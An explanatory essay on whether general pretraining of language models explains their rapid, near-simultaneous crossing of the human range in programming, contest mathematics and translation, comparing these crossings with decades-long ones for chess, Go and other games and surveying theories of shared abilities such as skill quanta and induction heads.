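# General pretraining as a cause of simultaneous AI progress across many human skills

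## Pretraining, the human range and the question of cause

A large language model is a neural network that produces text in response to text. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of its training, it learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large and varied collection. Between about 2020 and 2025, successive models of this kind went from poor to expert scores on professional exams, programming, translation and contest mathematics, with the same model handling all four. Chess engines, which have only one skill, took about half a century to go from beginner to champion. Researchers disagree about how much of this difference pretraining explains, and the answer affects forecasts of how fast AI will surpass human ability.

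### Predicting the next token

Language models process text as tokens, which are short strings, often whole words and sometimes parts of words. During pretraining, the model receives the opening of a text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) likens this task to autocomplete. *Intuitions on language models* (Wei, 2024) uses the example "On weekends, Dartmouth students like to ___". A well-trained model gives much of the probability to words like "drink" and "study" and almost none to "aardvark" or "zucchini". The training procedure compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next in the text, then adjusts the weights slightly so that this token gets more probability in similar contexts. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct answer is already in the text.

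Grammar and a little knowledge of students are enough to predict the Dartmouth sentence, but other texts require more. When a proof has just shown that a whole number's square is even and continues "so the number itself is", the next word follows from the argument. In a computer program that adds up a list of prices, the next token may depend on a name the programmer chose twenty lines earlier. When a page mentions an English word and then gives the French for it, only a model that has learned some French can predict the translation. Such translations appear in ordinary English web text. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) includes several from the model's training data, including one in which a speaker dislikes the word "perfume" and finds "parfum" somewhat better.

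Radford and colleagues made this point more formally. A translation exercise can be written as one string containing an instruction, an English sentence and its French version. Conventional training scores a translation system only on the French tokens, while pretraining scores a model on every token, including the French ones. A model that predicted the whole string as well as possible would therefore also translate as well as possible. They cautioned that training may not get near that optimum in practice. In their preliminary experiments, large models did learn several tasks this way, but much more slowly than under explicit supervision.

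### The pretraining loss

The standard measure of how well a model predicts is the pretraining loss, the average error of its predictions. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $P$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Lower is better. If the Dartmouth sentence ends in "study" and the model gave that word a probability of 0.2, the token adds 1.61 to the sum; at 0.4 it adds 0.92. A model that knew nothing and spread its probability evenly over GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8. (The unit, with natural logarithms, is the nat.)

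Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes and found that loss falls as a power law in each of three factors, the number of parameters, the amount of data and the amount of computation, as long as the other two are not the bottleneck. The exponents are small, so doubling the parameters reduces loss by only about 5%. At that rate, halving the loss through size alone would take a model about 9,000 times larger.

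However, a smooth average can hide uneven progress on individual tasks. Wei writes a model's overall accuracy at next-word prediction as a weighted sum over many kinds of task, some with weights as small as 0.002, and notes that performance on these tasks improves at different rates. A model could go from useless to good at a task with a small weight while its overall accuracy barely changed, so the loss curve alone doesn't show when a particular skill appears.

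### What later training adds

A freshly pretrained model has broad knowledge but doesn't reliably do what a user asks. Developers usually address this with supervised fine-tuning, which *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes as further training on curated pairs of instructions and responses. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may reflect human preferences, or it may come from an automatic check, such as a program that tests whether code runs or a sum is right. Reinforcement learning on such checkable tasks has become important for mathematics and programming.

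*K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on six openly released models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a current training pipeline in unusual detail. The developers pretrained their largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual data, much of it synthetic. This stage took most of the computation. In the next stage, "mid-training", they kept the same next-token objective but used about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, with more long documents, reasoning and code. They then trained five copies of the model by reinforcement learning, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following. Finally, they merged the copies into a single model and used supervised fine-tuning to address the remaining gaps.

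The word "pretraining" covers less of the training process than it did in 2020, and the boundary between pretraining and later stages has blurred. Mid-training uses the same method as pretraining but is directed at chosen goals. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes giving extra weight to science, mathematics and code at this stage as common practice, in preparation for reinforcement learning. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, find that earlier gains came largely from bigger pretraining runs, but that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training methods and from extra computation at the time of use. Any claim that pretraining caused the broad gains is therefore easier to examine with evidence from the earlier years than from the later ones.

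### From one system per task to GPT-3

Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022) recounts that for about two decades, much AI research consisted of training a neural network on labelled examples for a single task, such as detecting cats in pictures or translating English into Swahili. Radford and colleagues called the resulting systems "narrow experts" and wanted "competent generalists" instead. The two most ambitious attempts to train on several language tasks together had used 10 and 17 combinations of data set and objective, and Radford and colleagues doubted that people could keep building such combinations by hand at the scale required.

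Their alternative was GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI built in 2019 and trained only to predict text from about eight million web pages. To get a summary, the researchers put "TL;DR:" after an article and let the model continue. To get a translation, they wrote a few English sentences with their French equivalents and left the last translation blank. Both methods worked, but poorly. The summaries only just beat three random sentences from the article. The translation result still surprised the team, because they had filtered non-English pages out of the training data and only about ten megabytes of French remained.

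GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested it without changing its weights for any task. In the "zero-shot" condition the prompt held only an instruction; "one-shot" added a single worked example, and "few-shot" typically added between ten and a hundred. On tests that both models took, the change in one year was large:

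| Test | GPT-2 (2019) | GPT-3, few-shot (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| English to French translation (BLEU) | 5 | 32.6 |
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 11.5 | 39.2 |
| Factual questions, Natural Questions (% correct) | 4.1 | 29.9 |
| Questions about a passage, CoQA (F1) | 55 | 85.0 |

BLEU measures overlap with human translations, and F1 measures overlap with reference answers. People score an F1 of about 89 on CoQA. GPT-2 was given no worked examples on CoQA, but GPT-3 also reached 81.5 without them. Both models had the same training objective, which was not specific to any of these tasks. Brown and colleagues also compared eight models of different sizes and found that lower loss was associated with better results across a broad range of language tasks.

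The gains were very uneven. GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers reliably but got four- and five-digit sums right only some of the time. It scored at chance when asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. It translated into English much better than out of it, and 93% of its training words were English. Brown and colleagues also left open whether a model that picks up a task from its prompt is learning something new or recognising a pattern it met in training. Much of the later dispute about causes depends on which of these is true.

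### Human range and crossing time

Comparing language models with chess engines requires a common measure. The human range of a skill runs from the performance of an untrained beginner to that of the best living human. The lower end is partly a convention. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* points out that for most tasks, human ability extends all the way down to none, so a range that included everyone would start at zero. Crossing time is the calendar time AI takes to go from the bottom of the range to the top, or between two named points in it.

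Chess players have Elo ratings, which are calculated from their results against one another. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner at about 800 and the highest human rating on record at 2882. A 1957 program played at roughly 800, and the engine Rybka 1.2 had a rating of 2902 in 2006, which gives a crossing time of about 49 years. This figure is uncertain because the 1957 rating comes from a published diagram that has no stated source, and because using Deep Blue's 1997 match victory over the world champion Garry Kasparov as the endpoint gives 40 years instead.

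Crossing time is also measured in years, so a decade of work by a few hobbyists counts the same as a decade of heavy investment. Systems with one skill do not always cross the human range slowly. AI Impacts (2020) gives over thirty years for Go but only three for image classification, where the range runs from untrained to trained human performance.

### Three explanations

By early 2026, leading systems matched or exceeded experts on standardised tests from undergraduate law and chemistry to graduate-level science, according to Bengio and colleagues. OpenAI's GPT-4 had scored highly on many professional exams in 2023, and in 2025 models solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level. The same generation of systems still made mistakes when counting the objects in a picture.

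Several skills crossed much of the human range within a few years of one another, and they did so in one kind of model, often in the same set of weights. This needs explaining as well as the speed of progress, because faster chips and larger budgets could have sped up a dozen separate programs, each built for a single skill such as law, translation or algebra.

One explanation is that predicting varied text well enough forces a model to acquire general abilities, such as reasoning, that many skills share. Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis* states the strongest form of this view. A second explanation is that models acquire a skill when the training text contains enough of it. *Embers of autoregression*, by McCoy, Yao and colleagues, presents a similar idea, tracing models' successes and failures to the task of predicting internet text. The third is that laboratories deliberately chose exams,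 code and mathematics as targets and directed data, reinforcement learning and money at them.

All three explanations could be partly true, and their proportions matter because they imply different futures. If shared abilities are the main cause, the next general improvement would also lift skills that nobody aimed at, including some with little written record, so many fields might pass the human level at nearly the same time. If coverage is the main cause, progress should be quick where people have written a great deal and slow elsewhere. The pace of 2020 to 2025 would then be a poor guide to progress beyond the best human performance, since human text contains few examples of anything better. If deliberate work is the main cause, neglected skills should lag, and forecasters could watch which tasks are easy to check automatically and where the laboratories are spending.

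The time AI takes to cross the human range also matters in practice. *[Discussion] How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* treats the width of that range as determining how long AI will take to go from mattering economically to being able to threaten human survival. That interval is the time available for finding and correcting mistakes, and its length is one of the things disputed between the fast and continuous views of takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. In the narrow skills that AI Impacts examined, AI took on the order of decades to go from low to top human performance. Most of those skills were board games, though, and the group allowed that general intelligence might behave differently.

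## Crossing times in games and in language-model skills

Language models went from very weak results to the level of the best contestants in programming and mathematics in five or six years, and overtook professional reference translations in at most seven, while most game-playing programs took decades. The start and end points differ between skills, so these times are only roughly comparable.

| Skill | Start point | End point | Dates | Years |
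|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner | Above the best human rating | 1957–2006 | about 49 |
| Draughts | Beginner | Level with the world champion | about 1956–1994 | about 38 (at least 33) |
| Go | Beginner | Beats the top-ranked player | before 1987–2017 | more than 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner | Beats a strong professional | 1998–2018 | about 20 |
| Limit poker | Better than average | Unbeatable | 1997–2015 | 18 |
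| Labelling photographs (ImageNet) | Untrained person | Trained person | 2012–2015 | 3 |
| Contest programming (language models) | Writes short programs | Beats the world finalists | 2021–2026 | about 5 |
| Contest mathematics (language models) | Unreliable at four-digit sums | Perfect Olympiad score | 2020–2026 | about 6 |
| Translation (language models) | Barely translates into French | Better than professional references | 2019–2026 at the latest | at most 7 |

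### Games and image labelling

The dates for single-skill systems, except those for poker, come from case studies by AI Impacts (2020). The end of a crossing is usually easier to date than the start, because a public match marks the end, while early programs seldom entered tournaments and so had no ratings. For the start in Go, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses from the developer of a successful Go program and from a Go wiki that programs were better than human beginners by 1987. The crossing ended in 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player. It could have taken up to 49 years, since the first Go program dates from 1968. By October 2017, DeepMind had a version that won 89 of 100 games against the one that had beaten Ke.

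Arthur Samuel demonstrated a draughts program on television in 1956, and the president of IBM correctly predicted that showing it to shareholders would raise the share price by fifteen points. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) treats this as weak evidence of beginner-level play. The end date of 1994 slightly overstates the machine's progress, because the program Chinook became champion that year without ever winning a match against the world champion, Marion Tinsley. They drew six games before Tinsley withdrew because of illness.

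The end point used for StarCraft, a real-time strategy game, is below the top of the human range. Korzekwa (2020) counts from 1998, when the game came out, because people who write StarCraft programs said privately that beating a new player had been possible since then. Twenty years later, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a professional known as MaNa, who seems to have placed 13th in that year's championship circuit. Many observers objected that AlphaStar had won by controlling the game faster and more accurately than any person could, and Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, thought this mostly correct. A stricter limit on the program's speed would therefore make the end date later.

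Poker followed a similar pattern. According to *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, the program Loki played limit Texas hold 'em better than the average person in 1997, and Cepheus solved the game in 2015.

ImageNet is the clear exception among the single-skill cases. The task is to assign a photograph to one of 1,000 categories, with five guesses allowed. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) sets the bottom of the human range at a 19% error rate, the median for five untrained people (its researchers and a few friends). The top is 5.1%, the error rate of one annotator who had practised on several hundred images. A neural network called AlexNet passed the untrained group in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3%, and another network passed the annotator in 2015 with 4.5%. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* uses different thresholds and dates the crossing from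 2013 to 2017, which is still only four years.

This crossing may have been short partly because the human range is narrow. Nobody labels ImageNet photographs for a career, whereas a chess champion has usually trained since childhood. Language models, however, quickly crossed the human range in skills that the best people have trained in for many years.

### Contest programming

Programming contests provide the best record for language models, because organisers write new problems each time and publish the ranks. By 2021 language models could write short Python programs from a description. In February 2022 DeepMind announced AlphaCode, a language model it had trained further on contest problems. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) estimates that the model ranked, on average, in the top 54.3% over ten contests on the website Codeforces, slightly below the median entrant.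 Its estimated rank in individual contests ranged from the top 20.9% to the top 73.9%.

General models lagged behind the specialised AlphaCode for a while. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a Codeforces rating of 808 for GPT-4o, a general model released in 2024. That is better than only 11% of competitors. AlphaCode's estimated rating was 1238, though it sampled up to a million programs per problem before choosing ten to submit. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to train models that reason at length before answering. The first of these, o1-preview, reached 1258. The full o1 reached 1673, or the 89th percentile, and an early version of o3 reached 2724, or the 99.8th. OpenAI tested these models on contests held after its training data ended and searched for overlaps, so contamination is unlikely to explain the ratings.

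Codeforces percentiles depend on which users are counted. *Programming Is Hard -- Or at Least It Used to Be* (2022) cites an estimate that AlphaCode's rating of 1238 was in the top 28% of users who had competed in the previous six months. OpenAI put o1-preview's slightly higher rating at only the 62nd percentile (the top 38%). Ranks at a single event are easier to interpret because everyone attempts the same problems.

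At the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, OpenAI entered a version of o1 that it had prepared for the event. The system scored 213 out of 600 points, placing it at the 49th percentile. It had the same ten hours and 50 submissions per problem as the students, but it chose those submissions from thousands of candidates. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold. At the 2025 IOI, another OpenAI system beat all but five of 330 human contestants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). That year OpenAI's systems also solved all twelve problems at the world finals of the main university contest, including one that no human team solved.

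The models reached the top of the human range in July 2026, at the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo. The event has a heuristic division, where contestants improve an approximate solution to an open-ended problem, and an algorithm division, where they need exact solutions. OpenAI's model had come second in the heuristic division in 2025, and Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) notes that the company's models were not good enough to enter the algorithm division. In 2026 OpenAI won both. Its system solved all five algorithm problems and scored 8,300 points, against 4,300 for the best of the twelve human finalists. Two of the problems went unsolved by all twelve humans. The system took more than two hours to solve the two hardest problems.

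A second result followed within weeks. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that a language-model system specialised for contests scored 535.4 out of 600 at IOI 2026, under the same time and submission limits as the human contestants. The winning student, Xu Qiwen, scored 498.27 among nearly 400 contestants, according to *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (People's Daily Online, 2026).

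General models took about two years to go from the 11th percentile of contest entrants to first place in the world, or about five years counting from the first short programs.

### Contest mathematics and translation

Contest mathematics has fewer measurements at low skill levels. In 2020, GPT-3 often got the sum of two four-digit numbers wrong, which put it far below anyone who enters a mathematics contest. Models from Google and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in 2025, but five students beat them with perfect scores. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. ШІ вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) reports that in July 2026, systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu became the first to get full marks in the official grading. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks. Deedy Das, an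 American investor, separately tried the same questions on four other models and reported full marks for each.

Language models therefore reached the expert point in this skill in 2025 and the top of the contest range in 2026. The IMO admits only people under 20, so even a perfect score compares a model only with the best young contestants, not with research mathematicians.

The crossing time for translation is harder to date because there is no human champion to beat. The main evidence comes from the yearly evaluations of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), in which people judge the output of competing systems. In 2023 only two submissions used large language models. These systems did well in most language pairs, although GPT-4 had trouble with legal text and with the gender of speakers. The organisers subtitled that year's findings "LLMs are here but not quite there yet", as listed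 in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026). Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, declared that the era of language models had arrived but translation was "not solved yet". A year later Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, called for an end to easy test sets.

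WMT also commissions human translations as references. *REBEAL* (2026) ranks these references alongside machine systems in several WMT campaigns and concludes that they are no longer the best translations. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) also treats human-level systems as the normal case. This is good evidence that machines have passed the expert point, but weaker evidence about the top of the human range, since a commissioned reference may not be the best an outstanding translator could produce.

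Careful readers still find many errors in machine translations. *In the Blind* (2026) analyses the human evaluation from WMT 2026, which covered 48 systems and about 102,000 items. The annotators marked more than 561,000 errors and graded 49% of them as major. Those totals include weak systems as well as strong ones, so they are weak evidence about the best system.

### Human groups on a common scale

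Contests compare models with people one skill at a time. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to place groups of people and models on a single scale. It used a method from researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind that estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model together, so it can compare models that took different tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model, uses the same framework. The Policy Lab collected human scores from published studies and entered each group into the data as if it were another model.

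| Human group | Score on the scale | When the best models passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | Late 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Early 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | Not yet passed at the time of the study |
| Top performer | 4.53 | Forecast for October 2027 |

These dates apply to technical and scientific benchmarks and are based on few human scores, only two to four for most groups. The "top performer" group consists of two people who each scored 90%, the best player on a test of identifying where photographs were taken and a three-time IMO gold medallist. The "skilled generalist" score on the MATH benchmark comes from one doctoral student in computer science. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, experts scored 81.2% in one study and 69.7% in another.

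The choice of benchmarks matters even more than the number of scores. The Policy Lab removed eight of its 38 benchmarks because they are easy for people and have been hard for models. Most test common sense or simple visual reasoning. When those eight were included, the average human scored higher than both the skilled generalists and the domain experts.

This absurd ordering arose because researchers mostly gave the common-sense tests to ordinary people and the science tests to specialists. The method estimates a test's difficulty largely from what models get wrong, so ordinary people got credit for passing tests rated as hard, while specialists had no chance to earn the same credit. When the Policy Lab estimated scores for the tests each group hadn't taken, most expert groups moved back above the average human, but the average human still ranked too high. The neat progression from average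 human to expert therefore depends on leaving out the tests on which models and people differ most.

In late August 2026 the Policy Lab published a new version with four axes instead of one. Each model and human group has a separate ability on each axis, and each benchmark draws on the four abilities in its own proportions. The data cover only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark, so the scores alone did not determine a unique set of abilities. The researchers had to add assumptions, such as that a domain expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist on every axis, which means part of the human ordering is assumed. They also moved the IMO medallist from "top performer" to "domain expert", and an estimated score on the exam benchmark MMLU from "domain expert" to "high school top performer".

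The four axes give very different crossing dates:

- On scientific knowledge and reasoning, the best models had passed every human group, and every model since 2023 was above the human baselines. The Policy Lab attributes much of this to breadth of recall. Chemists with doctorates in the field scored only 43% on one of the chemistry tests.
- On agentic tasks, where a model works through a long job on a computer, the best models were just reaching the skilled generalist. The trend would take them past a committee of experts by mid-2027.
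- On "fluid intelligence", mostly abstract puzzles, the models had probably passed the average human. The trend reaches the domain expert in spring 2027 and the top performer in mid-2028.
- On older question-answering tests, humans led, but nobody had run the tests that define this axis on models newer than mid-2024.

Four of the ten runs of the analysis placed the human groups differently. In those runs, the best models were still below the average human on the abstract puzzles but close to passing every group on agentic tasks. The exact dates are therefore doubtful. The spread between the axes is more informative, because averaging them into a single score had hidden a gap of several years between scientific questions and abstract puzzles.

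Newer results have overtaken parts of both versions. The Policy Lab wrote in its first study that "elite individual performance remains out of reach for now", citing a benchmark of software optimisation and FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems. That no longer holds for mathematics. FrontierMath is one of the tests that define the scientific axis of the second version, where the best models had passed every human group. The Policy Lab's human figure for FrontierMath, 35%, is the share of problems that teams of strong undergraduates and specialists solved between them in four and a half hours. The IMO gives a clearer comparison with individuals, and the models of July 2026 equalled the seven students who got full marks.

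AI systems have also improved at puzzles. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the top score on the private version of ARC-AGI-2, one of the tests that define the fluid-intelligence axis, rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year. The average human test-taker in the Policy Lab's data scored 60%, and a panel of people together solved nearly all the puzzles. However, the 91.25% came from a system built for the competition, so it doesn't show by itself that general models have improved by as much.

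### Problems with the comparison

The first difficulty is that the crossings start at different skill levels. A chess rating of 800 belongs to a beginner, while someone near the bottom of the Codeforces rankings can already program well enough to enter contests. Limit poker allows a somewhat fairer comparison, since its timing starts with a program that was already better than average. The rest of that crossing took 18 years. AlphaCode ranked near the middle of the Codeforces entrants in early 2022, and OpenAI's system beat the world finalists about four and a half years later. With these starting points, the gap in crossing times between the two kinds of system is smaller but still large.

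The crossing time for chess is counted from the first complete chess program, but the seven-year crossing time for translation is counted from GPT-2, even though people had been building translation programs for decades. Someone who knows no French cannot translate a French sentence at all, so those early programs were already inside the human range. Counting from 2006, when WMT's comparisons begin, gives a crossing time of up to 20 years, and counting from the first translation programs would give a much longer one. The seven-year figure measures how fast general language models caught up in a field that specialised systems had already advanced.

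A test with a maximum score can't measure how far a model has passed the best humans once the model reaches that maximum. Chess ratings have no maximum, and they kept rising after programs passed the best humans. AI Impacts gives the best engine a rating of 2902 in 2006 and 3558 in 2020. At the IMO the maximum score is 42, so we can't tell from the 2026 results whether the models were slightly or vastly better than the seven students who matched them. A test can also cover only a narrow part of the human range, so a model may go from failing to perfect in a year or two without having crossed the rest of that range. The contest victories over human finalists are therefore stronger evidence than the perfect scores.

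Finally, programming, mathematics and translation are on the list partly because models have done well at them. Progress in physical skills has been slower. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* rated machines below humans in dexterity, except for specific tasks. Driving has also been slow. Vehicles completed a long desert course without a driver in 2005, but twenty years later driverless taxis still operated in only some cities. These skills need sensors and motors as well as text, so it is less surprising that machines reach human level in them later.

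Computer use is a more informative case, because the same language models attempt it and the work is entirely on a screen. On OSWorld, a test of ordinary tasks in desktop software, computer-science students who didn't know the programs completed 72.4% of them. The Policy Lab estimates that the best models reached the level of capable non-specialists like these on agentic tasks only in the summer of 2026, the same summer OpenAI's system beat the world's best contest programmers. The estimate is based on a few measurements of human performance.

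## The case that predicting text builds abilities shared by many skills

Supporters of the shared-ability explanation argue that a model eventually runs out of easy ways to predict text better, and can then improve only by learning abilities that many skills depend on.

### Why the last errors are the hardest

Gwern presents the argument by following one model through training. The model's error is given in bits per character, another way of expressing the pretraining loss. An untrained model needs 8 bits per character. Learning how often each letter and space occurs reduces the error to about 5 bits, and learning which words exist reduces it to 3 or 4. The model then learns associations, such as "Washington" often appearing near "Jefferson", and drops below 3. At about 2 bits its sentences start to make sense, and between 1 and 2 bits it can write a few sentences that sound human.

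The errors that remain are rare, so fixing them barely changes the average. If a sentence says that Janelle ate ice cream because she likes sweet things, a model with no grasp of names will write "he" half the time. Always getting such pronouns right would improve the average by less than 0.02 bits. Other mistakes affect the average even less, such as describing a character as alive and then, ten sentences later, as dead, or having ice cream melt in a freezer. To avoid these mistakes, a model needs some grasp of cause and effect and of what people know and want. Gwern puts human performance at about 0.7 bits per character and argues that a model could close the remaining gap only by learning such things.

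A model at first memorises sums instead of learning to add, because a short table of sums takes up less of the network than a general procedure for addition. But web text contains far more sums than any table could hold. As the data grow, the table has to grow too, while the procedure stays the same size, so at some point the procedure takes up less of the network. On this argument, the variety of the data matters as much as the amount, since a chess engine's training data never make it useful to learn anything more general than chess.

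A perfect predictor would need these abilities, but it does not follow that training can produce one. Gwern listed several ways it might fail. For example, learning the subtle lessons might require more text than exists, or a model might use all its capacity on surface facts. GPT-3 largely settled these doubts for Gwern, who estimates that its loss was about half that of GPT-2 and was struck by how well it learned new tasks from its prompt.

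*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), a later essay on Gwern's site, notes that even small models like GPT-2 appear to be better than people at predicting the next token, yet do far worse than people on most tests. It suggests that people may predict best where it matters most. If so, the human score of 0.7 bits is a poor marker of human-level ability, since two predictors with the same average error can make different errors. The essay still accepts that lower loss brings better skills.

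### From shared parts to shared skills

A language model uses the same weights for every kind of text, so training on novels, programs and recipes strengthens any component that helps predict all three. A component that helps only with crossword clues gets much less training. General-purpose components should therefore form early, and later skills can build on them.

The best-known example is the induction head, a component that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the model more likely to predict the token that followed it. It can complete a character's surname in a novel or a variable name in a program. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that induction heads recur in language models of different sizes and appear abruptly during training.

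Induction heads also provide a simple way of learning from examples in a prompt. Gwern argues that a large enough model learns a more general method, because web text is full of passages that set up a pattern and continue it, such as tables, glossaries and exercises with answers. The pattern varies between passages, and learning each one separately would take too much capacity, so the model does better by learning to work out the pattern from the passage. It can then do the same with a task that nobody had in mind during training, as GPT-3 did when given a few worked examples in its prompt.

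Recent experiments that start models on material without ordinary language support the idea of shared parts. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) describes models of up to 1.3 billion parameters that first trained on strings generated by simple algorithms, which made up only 0.1–0.3% of the training data. The models then reached the same loss as conventionally trained ones with 55% of the usual data for natural language, 67% for code and 86% for informal mathematics. The strings contained no facts about these subjects, so coverage can't explain why the models needed less data.

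The attention layers, which carry information between positions in the text, contributed most to the benefit for code, while the layers that process each position separately contributed most for language. This suggests that the benefit comes from a collection of reusable parts rather than one general faculty.

*PRECOCIAL* (2026) tested transfer between puzzles and language. It used automated search to find pretraining curriculums, written as code, that each suited a particular target. Curriculums optimised for two planning puzzles, Blocksworld and Sokoban, prepared models for language about as well as curriculums optimised for language. The Blocksworld curriculums beat a hand-written one in 9 of 12 runs, and the Sokoban curriculums did so in all 12. Curriculums for two other puzzles, the 8-puzzle and Countdown, transferred less well, so abstractness alone doesn't make training material useful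 for other tasks.

### Skills as discrete units

Michaud and colleagues offer a formal model of how such parts could accumulate. They suppose that predicting text depends on a very large number of separate units of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta. A model has either learned a given unit or not. Some units are useful more often than others, and training acquires the most useful ones first. Finally, usefulness follows a power law, so that the $k$-th unit helps with a fraction

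$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

of predictions, where $\alpha$ is a positive constant and $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ makes the fractions add up to 1. On the predictions that need it, learning a unit lowers the loss from $b$ to $a$. A model that has learned the first $n$ units therefore has an average loss of

$$L_n = a\sum_{k=1}^{n} p_k + b\sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} p_k \approx a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}.$$

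The loss that training can still remove shrinks as $n^{-\alpha}$, a smooth power law, even though the model learns each unit in a single step. If each unit takes up the same number of parameters, $n$ is proportional to model size, which gives the kind of scaling curve that Kaplan and colleagues measured.

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. Each input was a string of 600 bits. The first 500 identified the subtask, and the other 100 held the data. For each subtask, the network had to determine whether a different set of three data bits contained an odd or even number of ones. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the most common subtask accounted for about 35% of the examples, the tenth most common for 1.4% and the hundredth for 0.05%.

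The error on each subtask stayed flat and then fell sharply, generally sooner for the common subtasks. Averaged over all 500 subtasks, these sudden drops produced a smooth curve. Learning the hundredth subtask helps on its own examples as much as learning the first does, but it lowers the average error only about 1/600 as much. This matches Gwern's argument that late improvements are tiny on average but large in the cases that need them.

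Real language models fit the theory less closely. Michaud and colleagues found that loss fell with model size as a power law with an exponent of 0.083 in Pythia, a family of openly released models. With that exponent, their theory implies that doubling the number of units would remove about 5.6% of the reducible loss. The loss dropped suddenly at one model size on a few tokens, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. They interpret improvement at several sizes as a sign that the prediction depends on many units.

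This interpretation matters for shared abilities because, in the simplest version of the theory, every prediction depends on at most one unit and skills share no units. A skill like translation would need many units, and the theory explains simultaneous progress only if mathematics or programming uses some of the same ones. The learning order doesn't settle whether they do, because the units needed most often to predict the text are learned first, and the coverage explanation also predicts this order.

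Parts found in a small model may also be poor evidence about large ones. Michaud and colleagues looked for units by grouping 10,000 tokens according to which weights affected the model's predictions. They found recognisable skills, including continuing a numbered sequence, but the method required so much computation that they used it only on the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million parameters. The sizes of the groups followed a power law with an exponent of about −1.24, which matches the theoretical value of −1.08 within a margin of error of at least 0.2. They say the assumption that these units are discrete is probably their riskiest, and accept that scaling might change what networks learn instead of adding to it. Induction heads recur across model sizes, which is some evidence against that possibility, but they are only one component.

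Later theories drop the assumption that units are independent. In the "domino" model of *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), a model starts learning one skill when it finishes the previous one. The original theory predicts that loss falls more slowly with training steps than with model size, and it usually underestimates the rate for training steps. The domino model predicts equal rates, which seems closer to published results, although both models fail for some distributions of skills. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) describes related work in which language models learned component tasks before the tasks that combine them, and in which broad training supplied the prerequisites for a narrow skill. These dependencies fit the shared-ability view better than independent units do, because one basic ability can be a prerequisite for several others.

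### Equal loss and equal scores

If shared abilities are behind the broad gains, how well a model predicts text overall should indicate how well it does on particular tasks. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on a single mixture of English and Chinese text. They gave the models twelve tests in English and Chinese, covering trivia, common sense, reading comprehension, pronouns, exams and mathematical word problems.

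A small model trained for a long time can reach the same loss as a large model trained briefly. Du and colleagues found that such models also got nearly the same scores on each of the twelve tests. On English trivia, the correlation between loss and score was −0.99. On four tests, covering exams and word problems in each language, every model stayed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to improve. Researchers dispute whether gains like these are really sudden. One would expect a common threshold if the four tests depend on the same abilities, though Du and colleagues suggest only that these tests are harder than the others.

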